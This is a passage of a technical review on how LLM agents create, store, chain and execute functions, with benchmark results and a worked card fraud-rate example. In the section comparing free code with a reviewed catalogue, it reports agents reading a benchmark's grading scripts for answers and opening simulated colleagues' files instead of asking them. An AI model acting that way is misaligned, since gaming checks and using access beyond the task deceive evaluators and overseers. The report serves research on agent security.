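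The human-written functions helped every model, though perhaps not only because people wrote them. These functions send requests directly to the site, whereas a recorded series of clicks can fail when the page looks different. Many of GPT-4o's functions performed a long, very specific task, and the agents never called a large share of them. Lou and colleagues recommend writing short functions for operations that always work the same way and letting the agent make any decision that depends on the current page. When they rewrote GPT-4o's functions as plain-language instructions, GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the functions or with neither, probably because it could ignore a bad step.

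### Storing functions or writing new code each time

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether strong models benefit from keeping the functions they write. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 attempted 174 tasks from a simulated software company (TheAgentCompany) and 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law (APEX-Agents). In one condition, the agents had only a command line, through which they could run any code. In another, they also had a folder that persisted between tasks, and the prompt encouraged them to save reusable functions there.

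| | Created | Used at least once | Reused in a later task | Successful calls, reused functions | Successful calls, new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 21 | 19 | 12 | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 83.7% | 88.3% |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 32 | 29 | 14 | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80.1% | 86.2% |

Across the four rows, the agents used 68 of their 75 functions but reused only 42 in a later task. Reused functions were no more reliable than new code. For GPT-5.5 on APEX-Agents, most of the gap in reliability between the two came from calls whose arguments the function rejected. With the folder, the average score was 1.6 points lower on TheAgentCompany and 0.2 points lower on APEX-Agents, but both margins of error include zero.

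This result concerns storing functions, not writing them, because the agents with only a command line also wrote code whenever they needed it. Agents used some stored functions often, including one that extracts text from documents, which they used in 254 runs. A strong model can apparently rewrite such a function so easily that saving it makes little difference to the score.

Saved files can still help within a single long task. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol only a command line for desktop tasks. The model averaged 67.9% with a file system and 55.5% without one, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. It saved notes and intermediate results as well as functions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the functions contributed.

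### Training a model to write and use functions

In most of these systems, the model that writes functions gets no training signal from how well they work for their users. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2025) lists improving agents and their tools together as an open problem. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin et al., 2026) attempts this with SMITH, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train one model to both create and use tools. The training uses 13 kinds of puzzle with answers that a program can check.

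Half of each training batch consists of building tasks. The model sees four solved examples and writes a function with its schema. An evaluator, which is a regularly updated copy of the model itself, then tries to answer 16 harder questions by calling the function. The main reward is

r = f + e,

where f is 0.5 if the code and the schema match in form, and e is the share of questions answered correctly through a successful call. Twelve correct answers therefore give 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. The harder questions penalise functions that work only on the examples, the weakness that Cai and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 Turbo's functions. A judge model gives a separate score of up to 1 for quality. The training program halves that score if the code and schema disagree about the inputs, and replaces it with −0.5 if the code has a syntax error.

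In the other half, the model sees only schemas and has to answer a question by calling the right function. Writing vague schemas therefore makes the model's own later calls harder. A correct answer earns up to 2 points, and fewer if it takes more turns. With a limit of five turns, a correct answer earns 1.76 points after one turn and 0.6 after five.

The trained Qwen3-4B scored 79.9% on ten kinds of puzzle absent from training. The untrained model scored 58.3% with LATM's method and 76.5% with CRAFT, the best of the prompting methods tested. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 74.1% with LATM's method. In a separate comparison, the full method scored 78.3%, training on function writing alone scored 68.8%, and joint training without the judge scored 67.8%. The gain on new puzzles therefore depended on both the judge and combining the two jobs.

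The functions also helped a larger model. The 30-billion-parameter model averaged 76.6% over 25 tasks when it used functions from the trained 4-billion-parameter model, and 70.2% when it wrote its own.

### Whether the results conflict

Lou and colleagues found that functions written by a model mainly help models weaker than the one that wrote them, yet Tam and colleagues improved a large model's results with functions from a small one. Differences between the two studies' baselines explain much of the apparent conflict.

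| Study | Who writes and who uses | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | One model writes, five use | Operating the website step by step | Mainly weaker users gain |
| Mak and colleagues | Each model writes its own | Writing new code at a command line | No detectable gain in score |
| Tam and colleagues | Trained small model writes, large one uses | Large model writing its own functions | Large model gains 6.4 points |
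| Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues | Model may search for a function or not | Doing the division by hand | Larger Qwen3.5 models search less but succeed more; the largest Qwen3 model does badly at both |

Tam and colleagues showed that training can make a small model better at writing functions, but they did not report how the large model performs without functions, so their result does not show that a strong model needs them. Their puzzles also suit functions unusually well because one correct algorithm solves every question of a given type, whereas on a website the right action may depend on what the page shows.

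The strength of the model using the functions explains part of the pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not schedule meetings reliably, so a working function made a large difference, whereas Opus 4.8 could write the necessary code itself as needed. But the effect of model strength is hard to separate from that of reuse, because Cai and colleagues tested each function on 240 questions of the same type, while the office tasks of Mak and colleagues varied widely. A strong model might gain more from stored functions, at least in cost, if it received the same kind of request hundreds of times.

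Extra token use can also cancel a gain. Lou and colleagues found that adding functions generally increased token use, particularly with the largest catalogue. On APEX-Agents, agents used an average of 63,000 more tokens on tasks where they called stored functions than on the same tasks with a plain command line. None of these studies varied test quality while holding everything else fixed, so we can't tell how many of the disappointing results came from incorrect functions.

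A single card question about 2023 hardly justifies a stored function. If analysts ask for fraud rates every month, storing `fraud_rate_by_value` makes more sense and ensures that every answer uses the same definition. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), developers must validate and document new functions and integrate them without disturbing how the agent selects among the others. The documentation should name the handbook passage behind the formula, because if the company changes the definition, the stored function will keep using the old one.

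### Free code or a reviewed catalogue

A developer can let the agent run any code or restrict it to functions that people have reviewed. Mak and colleagues found that agents with only a command line, where they could run any code, scored 24.6 points higher on TheAgentCompany than agents with only a fixed catalogue, and 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents. The researchers wrote the 60 functions in the catalogue for TheAgentCompany, and these did not cover everything an agent could reach through the command line. Some of the difference may therefore come from missing functions, but a company's own catalogue will have gaps too.

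A reviewed catalogue limits what the agent can do. A security team can read each function, decide which data it may touch, and log every call by name. When the agent writes its own code, the team can't read every program before it runs, so it has to rely on isolating the environment. During development, Mak and colleagues found that agents with a command line took answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, or read the files of simulated colleagues instead of contacting them. The researchers had to block access to the scripts and encrypt the files. Tam and colleagues ran all generated code in an isolated environment, but they don't guarantee that their model won't write unsafe code in response to a malicious prompt.

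Even a reviewed function can do harm if it is called with the wrong arguments, and `fraud_rate_by_count` could pass any security review and still produce the wrong answer. The agent also can't complete the step until the review is finished. Mak and colleagues recommend the command line where a company can isolate it, and a fixed catalogue where security or legal rules require one, preferably with programs that combine the catalogue's functions.

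Storing a function increases the risk, because the agent may call it in later runs without reading its code. A company could therefore let the agent write code freely for single use but require review before any function enters the catalogue. For the card question, the agent could write its function in an environment with a read-only copy of the payments and no network connection, so the code could not alter the records or send them elsewhere. If the analysts want to keep the function, a reviewer would need to check about ten lines of code and five test payments.

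## Passing results from one step to the next

An agent with a sound plan and a suitable function for every step still has to connect the calls. It must make them in an order that fits the dependency graph, get each value before a later call uses it, and put that value in the right argument. Xu and colleagues note that agents often fail on long tasks because they build the wrong dependency graph, not because they choose one wrong function.

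### A stale value in the card question

A stale value was correct for an earlier purpose but doesn't fit the current one. Suppose the analyst first asks about 2022, and the agent finds that scheme B's payments totalled €250,000 that year. The analyst then asks about 2023. The agent gets three of the four new totals right, but for scheme B it reuses the 2022 figure, which is still in the conversation.

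| | Fraudulent value | Total value used | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | €1,000 (2023) | €100,000 (2023) | 1% |
| Scheme B | €2,000 (2023) | €250,000 (2022) | 0.8% |

The agent answers A. With the 2023 total of €50,000, scheme B's rate would have been 4%. The plan contained the right steps, and every function worked correctly. The division raised no error because it accepts any two numbers, and the result, 0.8%, is a believable fraud rate.

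The agent could also try to divide before it has a total for scheme B. The call needs two numbers, so the model has to fill in the second with something, perhaps scheme A's total or a guess. In the travel-budget example from the D-CORE experiments, Qwen3-8B made this mistake by writing a placeholder where the converted amount belonged, though a plausible number would have been much harder to notice.

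### A test of dependencies alone

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that isolates such mistakes. Its program, FuncBenchGen, generates tasks in which a model has to find the value of one variable by calling functions in a suitable order. The program creates the functions during the test, so no model can have seen them in training.

1. The program draws a dependency graph with a chosen number of needed functions and a chosen depth, which is the number of arrows in the longest chain.
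2. It adds distractors, which are functions the task does not need. A connected distractor accepts the output of a needed function, while a disconnected one shares no types with the needed functions.
3. It gives each function a random name, such as `func_yep`, and each variable a type, a more specific subtype and a random three-digit value.
4. It shows the model the function schemas and the starting values, but not the graph.

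The model has to work out from the types how the functions connect. For example, one function produces a value of `type_beo` with `subtype_dej`, which can only go to a function that accepts that subtype. Maekawa and colleagues found the task too easy when an output and the matching input had the same variable name.

A function returns the correct value only if all its inputs are right. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number without an error message, and the model may pass that number to later calls. The model can make several calls per turn, but no more than twice the minimum number needed in total.

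The table gives success rates averaged over all depths and distractor settings.

| Model | 5 functions needed | 10 functions needed | 20 functions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
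| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The number of calls explains only part of the decline. On tasks that needed ten functions, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% at depth 1, where nine functions feed directly into the tenth, but fewer than 30% at depths 4 to 8. All these tasks need ten correct calls, so the qⁿ formula with a fixed q would predict the same success rate at every depth. The success rates of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 recovered slightly at the greatest depths, where the graph is a single chain or close to one. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that this is because a graph with fewer branches leaves the model fewer choices at each step.

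Connected distractors did the most damage for most models. Disconnected ones had mixed effects. They lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate, but GPT-5 did better with them than with no distractors. The researchers suggest that the extra functions may have made GPT-5 choose its calls more carefully. The improvement could also be due to chance, because only 115 tasks had no distractors.

GPT-5 also needed to reason before calling functions. At its minimal reasoning setting, it solved more than half of the five-function tasks when there were no distractors, but fewer than 20% in every condition with distractors.

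### What went wrong in the calls

The test system logged every call, so a program could sort the faulty ones. It checked in turn whether the function existed, whether the number of inputs was right, whether the model already had the values it needed, and whether it used the right ones. Of GPT-5's 6,054 errors, 79.6% involved a value the model did not yet have, 20.4% involved a wrong value, and none involved a function that did not exist. The other models' errors followed a similar pattern, with 67% to 81% caused by values the models did not yet have.

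These percentages are based on faulty calls, not failed tasks, and a single failed task can contain many of them. A model with a low error count isn't necessarily reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash made only 235 errors because it usually stopped after about one call on the tasks it failed.

Maekawa and colleagues describe two of GPT-5's failures in detail. In one, the model obtained a correct value with its fifth call, but in its ninth call it used the output of a distractor instead. This resembles the card example, where the agent uses the wrong one of two available totals. In the other, GPT-5 never called two of the needed functions but still tried the final function twice, with values that belonged elsewhere.

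### What meaningless names leave out

Real names and descriptions usually help a model connect functions. `sum_payments` clearly produces something that a division could use, but the name `func_yep` doesn't show what the function produces. Realistic values help too, because an agent that calculates a fraud rate of 2,500% can tell that it has made a mistake. FuncBenchGen uses random three-digit numbers, so none of them looks wrong. Real functions also often return an error when an input is invalid.

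Models would therefore probably do better with a well-documented catalogue than these results suggest. But meaningful names can also mislead, as `fraud_rate_by_count` does when an analyst asks for "the fraud rate". Real tasks may also require an agent to repeat a step or choose between two courses of action, and FuncBenchGen tests neither. It is better suited to showing which graphs are difficult for models than to predicting a particular company's success rate.

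The results are also dated. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, came out in August 2025, and current models may do much better.

### When two easy steps become one question

Models can also have trouble combining steps when no function calls are involved. The questions in *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen et al., 2025) require a choice based on everyday knowledge, followed by one arithmetic operation. In one example, someone cleaning a kitchen and a bedroom mops the floors where possible. The kitchen has a 3.5 by 4 metre tiled floor, and the bedroom has a 4.5 by 5 metre carpet. The model must work out how many square metres the person mops. People don't mop carpets, so the answer is 14. A model that overlooks this and adds both rooms gets 36.5.

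The researchers also asked about each step separately. One version asked only for the everyday choice, and another supplied that choice and asked only for the arithmetic. They tested 61 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 180 questions. The median model scored above 85% on each step alone and got both steps right separately for nearly 75% of the questions, but it answered only 42% of the combined questions correctly. Among 16 models they analysed more closely, the average fell from 80% to 51%.

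| | Both steps right when asked separately | Combined question right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| SimpleRL 32B (trained to reason) | 93.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| People without special training | 78.9% | 82.8% |

The 45 people in the comparison showed no such drop. Their slightly higher score on the combined questions doesn't mean they found them easier, because different people answered the combined question and its parts.

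Alazraki and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The models showed almost no drop on two older tests, one combining two facts and the other combining two arithmetic steps. Length explained little of the drop, because adding the unneeded numbers to the everyday question lowered accuracy only moderately.

The researchers think that training data rarely mix the two kinds of reasoning, so models treat the combined question as pure arithmetic. A statistical test suggested that the combined questions were less like the models' training data than the separate steps were. The researchers also identified the neurons that most influenced Llama 3.1 8B's answers. The neurons for the combined questions overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic step but by only 3% with those for the everyday step. A model with 4 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, with overlaps of 54% and 10%.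 These results fit the explanation, but they come from two small models and don't show that the low overlap with the everyday step caused the wrong answers.

The drop could also be partly a failure of decomposition. The separate version includes the question of which floors a person can mop, but the combined version leaves it out. A model may be able to answer that question but not raise it on its own, like an agent that never opens the handbook. Alazraki and colleagues tried a prompt that had models write and answer their own follow-up questions, but the average drop only shrank from 29 to 27 points. Models could still have left out the crucial question, so this result doesn't rule out decomposition as a cause. A better test of whether models can pass on a result would be to give them both questions in sequence and have them use their own answer to the first in the second.

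Alazraki and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of closed models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 92% and 94% on the separate steps, so it must have done both correctly for at least 86% of the questions. It answered 71% of the combined questions correctly, a drop of at least 15 points. OpenAI's o3-mini, tested on only 60 questions, scored 88% on each step and 72% on the combination. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be smaller in current ones.

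### Nested calls

In a nested call, the output of one function becomes an argument of another. Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024), in *NESTFUL*, collected 1,861 tasks that require such calls, most of them mathematical word problems. As in Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies, later calls refer to earlier results by their labels. In this format, an agent could calculate scheme B's fraud rate as follows, with an invented `divide` function:

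```json
[
  {
    "name": "sum_payments",
    "arguments": { "scheme": "B", "year": 2023, "fraudulent_only": true },
    "label": "$var_1"
  },
  {
    "name": "sum_payments",
    "arguments": { "scheme": "B", "year": 2023, "fraudulent_only": false },
    "label": "$var_2"
  },
  {
    "name": "divide",
    "arguments": {
      "arg_0": "$var_1.total_eur$",
      "arg_1": "$var_2.total_eur$"
    },
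    "label": "$var_3"
  }
]
```

The model can write all three calls before any of them runs, because the surrounding program fills in the values later. This means the model can't miscopy a number, but it can refer to the wrong label. If it swapped the two references in the last call, the result would be 25 instead of 0.04.

GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, reproduced the whole reference sequence for 28% of the tasks and reached the right final answer for 60%. The second figure is higher because a different sequence can also lead to the right answer. GPT-4o was much better at choosing functions (an F1 score of 0.74) than at filling in their arguments (0.41). Several models trained specifically for function calling got almost no tasks right. Some may have failed because they had never seen the label notation in training.

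Newer results suggest that training helps a lot. *TIER* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained with rewards based on executing its calls. It reached 75% with three examples in the prompt, compared with 60% for both GPT-4o and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

### Looped language models

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, tested a change to the model itself. An ordinary language model runs its input through a series of layers once for each token it writes. A looped model runs it through the same layers several times and refines its internal representation, h, on each pass:

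h⁽ᵗ⁾ = F(h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾),

where F stands for the shared layers and t for the number of the pass. The model does more computation per token without needing more parameters. Ouro-2.6B, the larger of the two main looped models in the study, has 2.6 billion parameters and makes up to four passes.

| Model | Functions (F1) | Arguments (F1) | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B, looped, trained further on function calls | 0.922 | 0.680 | 37.1% |
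| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 0.971 | 0.703 | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.979 | 0.774 | 34.5% |

On NESTFUL, the looped model reached the right answer 7.9 points more often than an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters and 2.6 points (about 48 tasks) more often than one with 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model is the fairer comparison because four passes through a small model take about as much computation as one pass through a larger one. Both Qwen models scored higher than the looped model on functions and arguments, so its advantage appears only in the final answers.

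The gap was far wider when Popescu and colleagues gave an untuned Qwen3-4B the same extra training as Ouro, after which it solved only 6.3% of the tasks. Before that training, it had solved none, while Ouro-2.6B had solved 19.0%, so Qwen3-4B may mainly have had trouble with the format. It is hard to tell how much of any gap comes from looping, because no ordinary model with the same original training as Ouro is publicly available.

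Changing only the number of passes within one model gives better evidence. On a sample of 500 tasks, both Ouro models gave more right answers with more passes. In one task, Ouro-1.4B had to turn a list of numbers into text and then clean up the text. With one pass per token, it called a function that was not in the catalogue and left out the second step. With two, it included the second step, but the first function was still not in the catalogue, and it referred to an output that did not exist. With three, it chose both functions correctly and passed the first one's result to the second.

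All these models are small, and the tests did not require them to recover from a failed call. Even the best looped result is well below the 75% in *TIER*, although the two studies may have used different prompts.

### Keeping track of values

A developer can reduce these errors without changing the model, for example by storing every result under a descriptive name and having the model pass the name instead of copying the number. If the agent asks to divide by `total_B_2023` before that total exists, the application can reject the call. If the agent passes `total_B_2022` by mistake, the application would accept it because that total exists, but the year in the name makes the mistake easier to notice. A program gives the agent named values automatically, as variables.

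Recording where each value came from also helps. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training conversations, tags every argument with its source, such as an earlier function's output or a user message, and with the number of turns since the value first appeared. In the card example, these tags would show that scheme B's total came from a call made for the previous question.

Ordinary type checks can't detect a stale value, because the totals for 2022 and 2023 are both numbers. The application can store more detail with each value:

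```json
{
  "name": "total_B_2022",
  "value": 250000,
  "unit": "EUR",
  "scheme": "B",
  "year": 2022,
  "source": "call 2"
}
```

A function that calculates fraud rates could then require two amounts in euros for the same scheme and year. It would reject the 2022 total, and would also return an error if the agent had swapped the two schemes' totals. Whoever writes the check still has to know that the handbook measures fraud by value.

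The application can also restate what the agent already knows. Maekawa and colleagues added a list of all known values to every function result. On 80 tasks with five needed functions and up to 40 connected distractors, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse, so a developer should test the list with the model in use.

The list in that experiment also repeated wrong values from the model's faulty calls. This could be harmful in a long run, since Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes in the record made some models less accurate. An application can limit the risk by listing only the values that the remaining steps need. Before the final division in the card question, the list would contain the four totals for 2023 and the handbook's definition, but not the total for 2022.

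## Writing the combined solution as a program or as separate calls

Once an agent has read the handbook's definition, it can finish the card question in three ways. It can make one call per turn and read each result before choosing the next call. It can write a short program that makes all the calls and keeps the results in variables. Or it can write a logical query, which describes the answer using relations a developer has already defined, and let an interpreter find the answer.

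The table compares separate calls with a program, in slightly simplified notation.

| Step | One call per turn | Program |
|---|---|---|
| A's fraudulent value | `sum_payments("A", 2023, true)` → 1000 | `fraud_a = sum_payments("A", 2023, True)` |
| A's total value | `sum_payments("A", 2023, false)` → 100000 | `total_a = sum_payments("A", 2023, False)` |
| B's fraudulent value | `sum_payments("B", 2023, true)` → 2000 | `fraud_b = sum_payments("B", 2023, True)` |
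| B's total value | `sum_payments("B", 2023, false)` → 50000 | `total_b = sum_payments("B", 2023, False)` |
| A's rate | `divide(1000, 100000)` → 0.01 | `rate_a = fraud_a / total_a` |
| B's rate | `divide(2000, 50000)` → 0.04 | `rate_b = fraud_b / total_b` |
| Answer | The model compares 0.01 with 0.04 and answers B | `print("A" if rate_a > rate_b else "B")` |

Like the labels in nested calls, the program's variables keep the model from miscopying a number, but the model can still combine the wrong ones, for example by dividing `fraud_b` by `total_a`. If the program tried to use `total_b` before assigning it, Python would stop with an error. This helps catch the most common mistake in the tests by Maekawa and colleagues, which was using a value before obtaining it.

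The program also needs fewer model turns. With twenty schemes, separate calls would mean 40 sums and 20 divisions, while a program would need only a loop. The agent still needs the handbook's definition either way, so a sensible agent would look it up with an ordinary call before writing the program.

### How a program calls outside functions

Developers call this arrangement code mode or programmatic tool calling. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, part of the company's current documentation, describes how it works:

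1. The developer marks the functions that a program may call.
2. The model writes a Python program, which runs in an isolated container.
3. When the program reaches a function call, it pauses. The application receives the function's name and arguments, with a label showing which program made the call.
4. The application runs the function and returns the result to the program, not to the model.
5. When the program finishes, the model sees only its final output.

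The main saving comes from step 4. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives the example of finding out which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets. Each employee has 50 to 100 expense items, so separate calls would put over a thousand items into the model's context. A program can add up the items and return only the two or three employees who overspent. In Anthropic's internal tests on complex research tasks, this method reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy also improved a little, for example from 25.6% to 28.5% on retrieving internal knowledge.

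Large results also cause trouble when the agent only has to move them. In Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, an agent copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a Salesforce record. With separate calls, the model has to read the whole transcript and write it out again, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A program can hold the transcript in a variable, so the model doesn't have to read or rewrite it. The post's other example, a reduction from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, comes from loading only the function descriptions the agent needs. An agent making separate calls could achieve much of that reduction by searching the catalogue.

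Programs save money on some tasks but not others. Anthropic reports 38% fewer billed input tokens on a project-management benchmark with 75 functions, with no change in accuracy. On simulated customer service, where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, scores also stayed the same but costs rose by about 8%. The function calls for the card question return only four totals, so a program would save few tokens.

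### The same functions with and without code

A fair comparison must give the program and the separate calls the same functions. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that wrote code at a command line with agents limited to a published MCP catalogue. Across 729 office tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 73.5% at the command line and 38.8% with the catalogue. As in the tests by Mak and colleagues, though, missing functions explain part of the gap. In one case, the agent using the catalogue had to order an iPad but had no function for placing orders, so it created a support ticket instead.

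*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches more closely. It simulates a mobile game, a music service and a meeting planner, and includes 323 tasks that require changes to the data, such as booking a room and inviting the right people. It uses end-state grading with no partial credit. In the basic test, models can only make ordinary function calls. In the extension, E-Bench-Code, they can also write Python programs that call the same functions but cannot access the database directly.

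Eleven models attempted each task three times. All of them had a higher average success rate with code.

| Model | Average success, calls only | Average success, with code | Pass^3, calls only | Pass^3, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.79% | 77.61% | 58.82% | 65.80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.03% | 77.19% | 57.59% | 66.90% |
| Opus-4.8 | 68.78% | 81.11% | 50.81% | 68.66% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 42.62% | 62.54% | 21.98% | 40.49% |
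| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.47% | 47.68% | 17.34% | 25.35% |

The average number of calls per task fell from 60.42 to 15.86. This counts only calls that the model issued itself. A program that ran a function fifty times counted as one call, so the functions may have run as often as before.

In this design, a program can page through a long list, keep every item that meets a condition and add up the results, but the model still has to decide which list to fetch, which condition to apply and what to change. With code, success rose by 10.6 points on tasks that involved filtering by several conditions, 10.1 points on tasks that required retrieving a complete set of data, and 7.6 points on tasks with boundary judgments, such as whether a meeting room is large enough or available at a certain time.

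This pattern supports the distinction only weakly. The largest and smallest gains differ by three points, and tasks have 2.7 of these labels on average, so many tasks count towards both gains. The failures that remain with code are better evidence. Opus-4.8 failed almost a fifth of its attempts, and no model solved even 70% of the tasks in all three attempts. Some of these failures may be programming mistakes, but a correctly written loop also gives the wrong result if the model chose the wrong condition.

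The size of the gains is uncertain too. Zheng and colleagues describe the tasks as identical in both tests, but the Pass^3 scores with code for nine of the eleven models match 284 tasks, not 323. If the 39 missing tasks were unusually hard, leaving them out would have raised the scores. But even if Opus-4.8 had failed all 39 without code, its success rate without code on the rest would have been about 78%, still below 81.11%. The same calculation gives about 48% for Gemini-3.5-Flash, so most of its gain would remain. The tasks also suit programs well, because the model that wrote them could run code and the researchers removed tasks that a weak model solved easily.

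### Large catalogues and undescribed outputs

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) measured how the size of the catalogue affects both forms. Rai tested Qwen3.8-27B in a simulated company with 42 functions, then added up to 1,958 real but irrelevant ones. In the plain version, the model received every schema on every turn and made ordinary calls. In code mode, it had one function for searching the catalogue and another for running a program.

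| Functions in the catalogue | Plain MCP: tasks solved | Plain MCP: tokens per task | Code mode: tasks solved | Code mode: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 9 of 10 | 16,076 | 10 of 10 | 4,112 |
| 200 | 8 of 10 | 148,047 | 10 of 10 | 7,766 |
| 2,000 | 0 of 10 | Did not fit in the context | 9 of 10 | 11,942 |

These runs used only ten tasks and one random seed, so the differences in success at 42 and 200 functions could easily be chance. The difference in tokens is too large to be chance, but much of it comes from searching the catalogue, not from writing programs.

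In a larger test that separates these effects better, Rai gave three models 119 tasks and had a small selection model shortlist functions from the catalogue of 42. With the shortlist, Qwen's success rate was 82.4% when it made ordinary calls and 98.3% when it wrote programs. Gemma-4-26B rose from 86.6% to 93.3%, and Nemotron-3-Nano from 56.3% to 67.2%. After allowing for the fact that the tasks came from only 21 templates, the advantage of programs was statistically clear only for Qwen, on a measure that combined success with tokens and time. Rai also cites a comparison of 14 models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in which 11 did at least as well with code as with ordinary calls.

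Programs depend heavily on good descriptions of what functions return. A model making separate calls sees each result before deciding how to use it, but a model writing a program has to know the format in advance. If the schema for `sum_payments` didn't list its `total_eur` field, the model might write `result["total"]`, and the program would fail. When Rai removed the descriptions of return values, success in code mode fell from 89.1% to 66.4% for Gemma and from 55.5% to 16.0% for Nemotron. Both models then did worse than with ordinary calls and the full catalogue. Qwen's success fell by less than two points. A developer who wants to use code mode with a weaker model should therefore first document what the functions return.

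### A query built from predefined parts

Coelho and colleagues want to avoid unrestricted code without fixing every sequence of steps in advance. In their approach, the model writes a query in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Developers define predicates, which are named relations (such as the relation between a scheme, a year and a total), and the model combines them. The query below answers the card question using three invented predicates, `scheme`, `total_value` and `fraudulent_value`, along with Prolog's built-in operations.

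```prolog
?- findall(Rate-Scheme,
           ( scheme(Scheme),
             total_value(Scheme, 2023, Total),
             fraudulent_value(Scheme, 2023, Fraud),
             Rate is 100 * Fraud / Total ),
           Rates),
   max_member(_-Best, Rates).
```

Words that begin with a capital letter are variables. For each scheme, Prolog finds the two totals and calculates the rate, then takes the highest rate and returns `Best = b`. The model doesn't have to write the loop. If the model put the calculation before the two totals, Prolog would stop with an error because the variables would have no values yet.

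Coelho and colleagues chose Prolog partly because the language is stable and its small size makes invented functions less likely. They also wanted predicates that only return information and have no side effects, because these make it easier to follow how data moves through a query. Each predicate has typed inputs and outputs. For example, `query_data` takes a table name, a filter and a list of columns, and returns a header followed by rows of data.

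The planner prompt contains the user's request, the available predicates, a description of the database and worked examples. The model must write a plan, the query and a list of gaps, then score its own work. The score starts at 1.0 and falls to zero if the query uses a value before obtaining it. It falls by 0.2 if the query uses a predicate that the model wrote, and by 0.4 if it passes a table with its header still attached to an operation that expects only data. The model is supposed to write the query with the highest score.

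These rules discourage some common mistakes, but the model applies them to its own work and may miss its own errors. In the *StepBench* tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found a misplaced step only two times in three. The rules also cover how the query uses its parts, not what the user meant, so a query that counted payments could score 1.0 and still answer A.

Coelho and colleagues add an outside check by compiling the query, which finds code that breaks the language's grammar. This takes very little work, and a program could even repair small mistakes. However, standard Prolog does not enforce types when it compiles a query, so the developer would need a separate type checker to reject a column name where a table belongs.

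The paper claims that experiments on DABstep showed improved precision and coverage, but it reports no accuracy score, only a list of 29 functions. To get them, the researchers had a language model expand a few sample questions into many similar ones and identify the data sources, calculations and displays that the answers would need. They recommend that people review the result. The list includes `calculate_merchant_fraud_rate` but nothing named for the fraud rate of a card scheme, even though one of the paper's two sample questions is about that rate. The agent might still answer that question by combining the more general functions for filtering and aggregating, but the paper doesn't show whether it could.

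### Current results on DABstep

In early 2025, the best agent solved 14.55% of the hard tasks in DABstep. The two best validated systems now solve 89.95% and 87.57%, according to *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026). The developers of the leading system tested candidate helper functions against the benchmark's correct answers and kept the ones that worked. The benchmark's rules don't forbid this, but the resulting score reflects preparation for these particular questions more than the ability to handle new ones. Validation has now closed, according to Adyen's *DABStep Leaderboard*, and the company has announced a second version of the benchmark.

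Ye's own experiment comes closer to testing the idea behind the Prolog system, although it uses the database language SQL. Four models wrote queries for the DABstep tasks with only the database schema, with the company's manual also in the prompt, or with functions that looked up one definition at a time. As a control, Ye also ran the lookup functions with all the definitions removed.

| Hard tasks solved | Schema only | Manual in the prompt | Lookup without definitions | Lookup with definitions |
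|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.9% | 22.9% | 19.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% | 42.9% | 22.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 23.8% | 38.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% | 50.3% | 51.2% | 77.4% |

The definitions made a larger difference than the lookup functions for every model. They also worked much better when the model could look them up one at a time. Ye checked whether the queries contained all six conditions of the rule for matching fees to payments. At most 9% of any model's queries did when the manual was in the prompt, compared with 39% to 98% with lookup. The scores may be a few points too high, because the benchmark's answers are not public and Ye had to reconstruct them.

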